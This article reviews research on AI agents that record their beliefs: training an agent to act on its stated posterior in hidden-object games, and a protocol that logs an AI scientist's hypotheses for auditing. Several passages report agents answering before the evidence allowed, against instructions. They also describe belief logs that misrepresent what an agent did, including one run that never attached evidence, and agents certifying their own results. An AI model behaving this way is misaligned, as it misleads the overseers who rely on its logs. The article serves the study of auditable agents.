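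Suppose the agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding the cylinder, which is under cup 4. The exact posterior gives cups 2 and 4 a probability of ½ each. The table shows four things the agent might do next.

| Stated belief | Action | Does the belief match the evidence? | Does the action fit the belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cups 2, 4 | lifts cup 2 | yes | yes |
| all cups | lifts cup 2 | no, too wide | yes |
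| cups 2, 4 | answers cup 4 | yes | no |
| cup 4 | answers cup 4 | no, too narrow | yes |

In the last two rows, the agent gives the correct answer only by luck. Checking the stated beliefs against the evidence would reveal no fault in the third row, and checking whether the action fitted the belief would reveal none in the fourth.

Sin and colleagues tested three models that can process images, each with 4 to 8 billion weights, on three sets of tasks. HiddenGames includes the cups, Minesweeper and other puzzles. In Pro-Worlds, the agent sees a large picture through a small moving window. RoboQuest takes place in simulated kitchens. In HiddenGames and Pro-Worlds, the researchers counted the evidence as sufficient when the most probable answer had a posterior of at least 0.95. RoboQuest has no exact posterior, so they counted the evidence as sufficient once the agent had made all the observations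 the task required.

The untrained models often answered too soon. Depending on the model and the set of tasks, they gave a final answer on between 3% and 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and the model had itself listed several possible answers. A model might do this because it prefers to take fewer steps, in which case its actions would reflect its utilities rather than a disregard for its beliefs. But the prompts told the models to answer only once the evidence identified the answer, so answering early at least violated their instructions. Akke and colleagues found better agreement between what models stated and what they did, but their models were choosing which experiment to run, not when to stop.

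### Training an agent to act on its beliefs

The usual way to train such agents is to reward correct final answers. This rewards a lucky guess as much as a justified answer, and on average it made these agents slightly worse. Sin and colleagues instead developed Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs, which rewards each action by comparing it with the choice of a teacher that knows the exact posterior $b$. The teacher does not know where the cylinder is. It compares the value of answering now with the expected value of gathering more evidence, and gives each action $u$ a probability $\pi^*(u \mid b)$. The agent's reward is

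$$R = \log \pi^*(u \mid b).$$

In the cups example, lifting cup 2 or cup 4 has a reward of about 0, and answering has a reward of −7.42, even if the answer is right. At each point in a game, the agent generates several possible turns, and training makes the turns with higher rewards more probable. The reward doesn't depend on the stated belief, but training changes the probability of the whole turn, including the line before the action.

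After training, the agents answered on only 0.1% to 2.2% of turns where the evidence was insufficient and the line they had written named several answers. Their accuracy rose by an average of 17.1 percentage points across the nine combinations of model and task set. The share of games in which they answered with sufficient evidence rose from 8% to 51% on HiddenGames, from 0.4% to 12% on Pro-Worlds and from 36% to 74% on RoboQuest.

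Their stated beliefs did not consistently become more accurate. The table shows how often each line listed exactly the right possibilities before and after training. The standard for RoboQuest was looser.

| Task set | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames | 47.8% → 60.3% | 46.8% → 41.0% | 48.4% → 45.5% |
| Pro-Worlds | 82.4% → 75.0% | 77.1% → 69.3% | 75.7% → 70.8% |
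| RoboQuest | 83.8% → 84.2% | 72.0% → 77.9% | 73.7% → 85.9% |

These figures partly reflect the trained agents' longer games, which take them into situations the untrained agents rarely reach. In situations that both reached while several answers were still possible, the trained agents' lines were exact more often for every model. Even so, Sin and colleagues attribute most of the drop in premature answers to a change in how the agents act on a given kind of line. They estimate that this change accounts for 53% to 83% of the drop on the tabletop games, which include the cups, and nearly all of it on Pro-Worlds.

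In a tabletop game, when a trained agent answered and its belief line named a single possibility, that possibility was correct only 57% of the time, or 70% when the evidence was sufficient. Across all the tasks, the share of games in which agents collected enough evidence but misread it and answered wrongly rose from 2–4% to 10–15%.

An agent's log can become more accurate while its performance gets worse, so comparing agents by the accuracy of their logs can favor the worse one. Sin and colleagues added a reward for accurate lines when training Qwen3-VL-4B and kept the rest of the training the same. The share of exact lines rose from 39% to 57% on HiddenGames and from 60% to 82% on Pro-Worlds. But the agent's accuracy hardly changed on HiddenGames, fell from 23.9% to 21.7% on Pro-Worlds, and fell from 55.5% to 45.8% on RoboQuest.

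The link between the stated belief and the action is also less certain than the paper's title implies. The trained agents' stated beliefs and actions usually agree, but a single hidden calculation could produce both. A more direct test would be to change "cups 2, 4" to "cup 4" before the agent acts and see whether it answers, as Mohammadpour and Franke did with the beliefs inside their networks.

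A stated list of possibilities also can't show that one possibility is more probable than another, so it fully represents the posterior only when all the remaining answers are equally probable. The training method needs a simulator with a known prior and a known likelihood for every observation. Such simulators exist for many games but for few real investigations.

### A belief log for scientific research

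In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) use stated beliefs where no simulator can supply the right answer. Their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol gives an AI agent tools to record its hypotheses while it does research. They tested it on questions in materials science, such as which crystal structure a certain simulation method favours for each compound in a family, and why.

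When the agent proposes a hypothesis, it states a prior probability and its reasons. It then runs a test, attaches the result to the hypothesis, and states a new probability, again with reasons. The software records each entry and never deletes any. The agent may mark a hypothesis as supported only if its probability is at least 0.8, and as refuted only if it is at most 0.2. If the agent can't test a hypothesis any further, it can set the hypothesis aside with an explanation.

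This is a much fuller record than a list of posteriors, but Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that its beliefs are "elicited rather than computed". For example, the agent raised its probability for one hypothesis about the arrangement of atoms from 0.45 to 0.83 after two tests. The odds rose by a factor of about six, so if the agent used Bayes' rule, it must have judged the results about six times as probable if the hypothesis was true as if it was false. The protocol does not collect likelihoods, so an auditor can only use the agent's written reasons to judge whether six is reasonable.

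Takahara and Mizoguchi compared this agent with one that used the same language model to plan its work but lacked the protocol. The planning agent spent 83% of its recorded research steps on tests and none on revising beliefs. The comparison included only three runs of each agent, and the way revisions were counted partly determined the result. Under the protocol, a step counts as a revision when the agent changes a recorded probability, and the planning agent had no probabilities to change.

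Across three research questions, every hypothesis with a prior above 0.7 ended up marked as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi admit that the agent may have given high priors only to hypotheses that deserved them, or may not have tested them severely enough. If the agent were well calibrated, ten independent hypotheses with a prior of 0.8 would all be true only about 11% of the time. The agent's hypotheses were not independent, since it made some of them by combining others, so the perfect record is less surprising than that figure suggests. The combined hypotheses had an average prior of 0.81, which already meets the numerical requirement for support.

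The agent also decides which of its own computational results can change a belief, because it must first certify that the method was adequate and the result valid. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest replacing this self-certification with automatic checks where possible, or having a separate agent review the evidence.

The record also depends on whether the agent uses it. In one run with an older model, GPT-4.1, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations, but never attached the results to any hypothesis. Its log would show three unchanged priors, as if it had found no evidence.

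Some systems use ordinary software for the arithmetic. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026) describes a program that records whether a language model succeeds each time it follows one of a set of reusable instructions, and calculates a posterior for each instruction's reliability. An instruction that has worked on its only trial therefore does not count as 100% reliable. On one set of tasks, using these posteriors to revise the instructions raised the success rate from 80% to 95%. An auditor can check every update in such a log, but the log covers only the instructions' reliability, not the language model's beliefs about its task.
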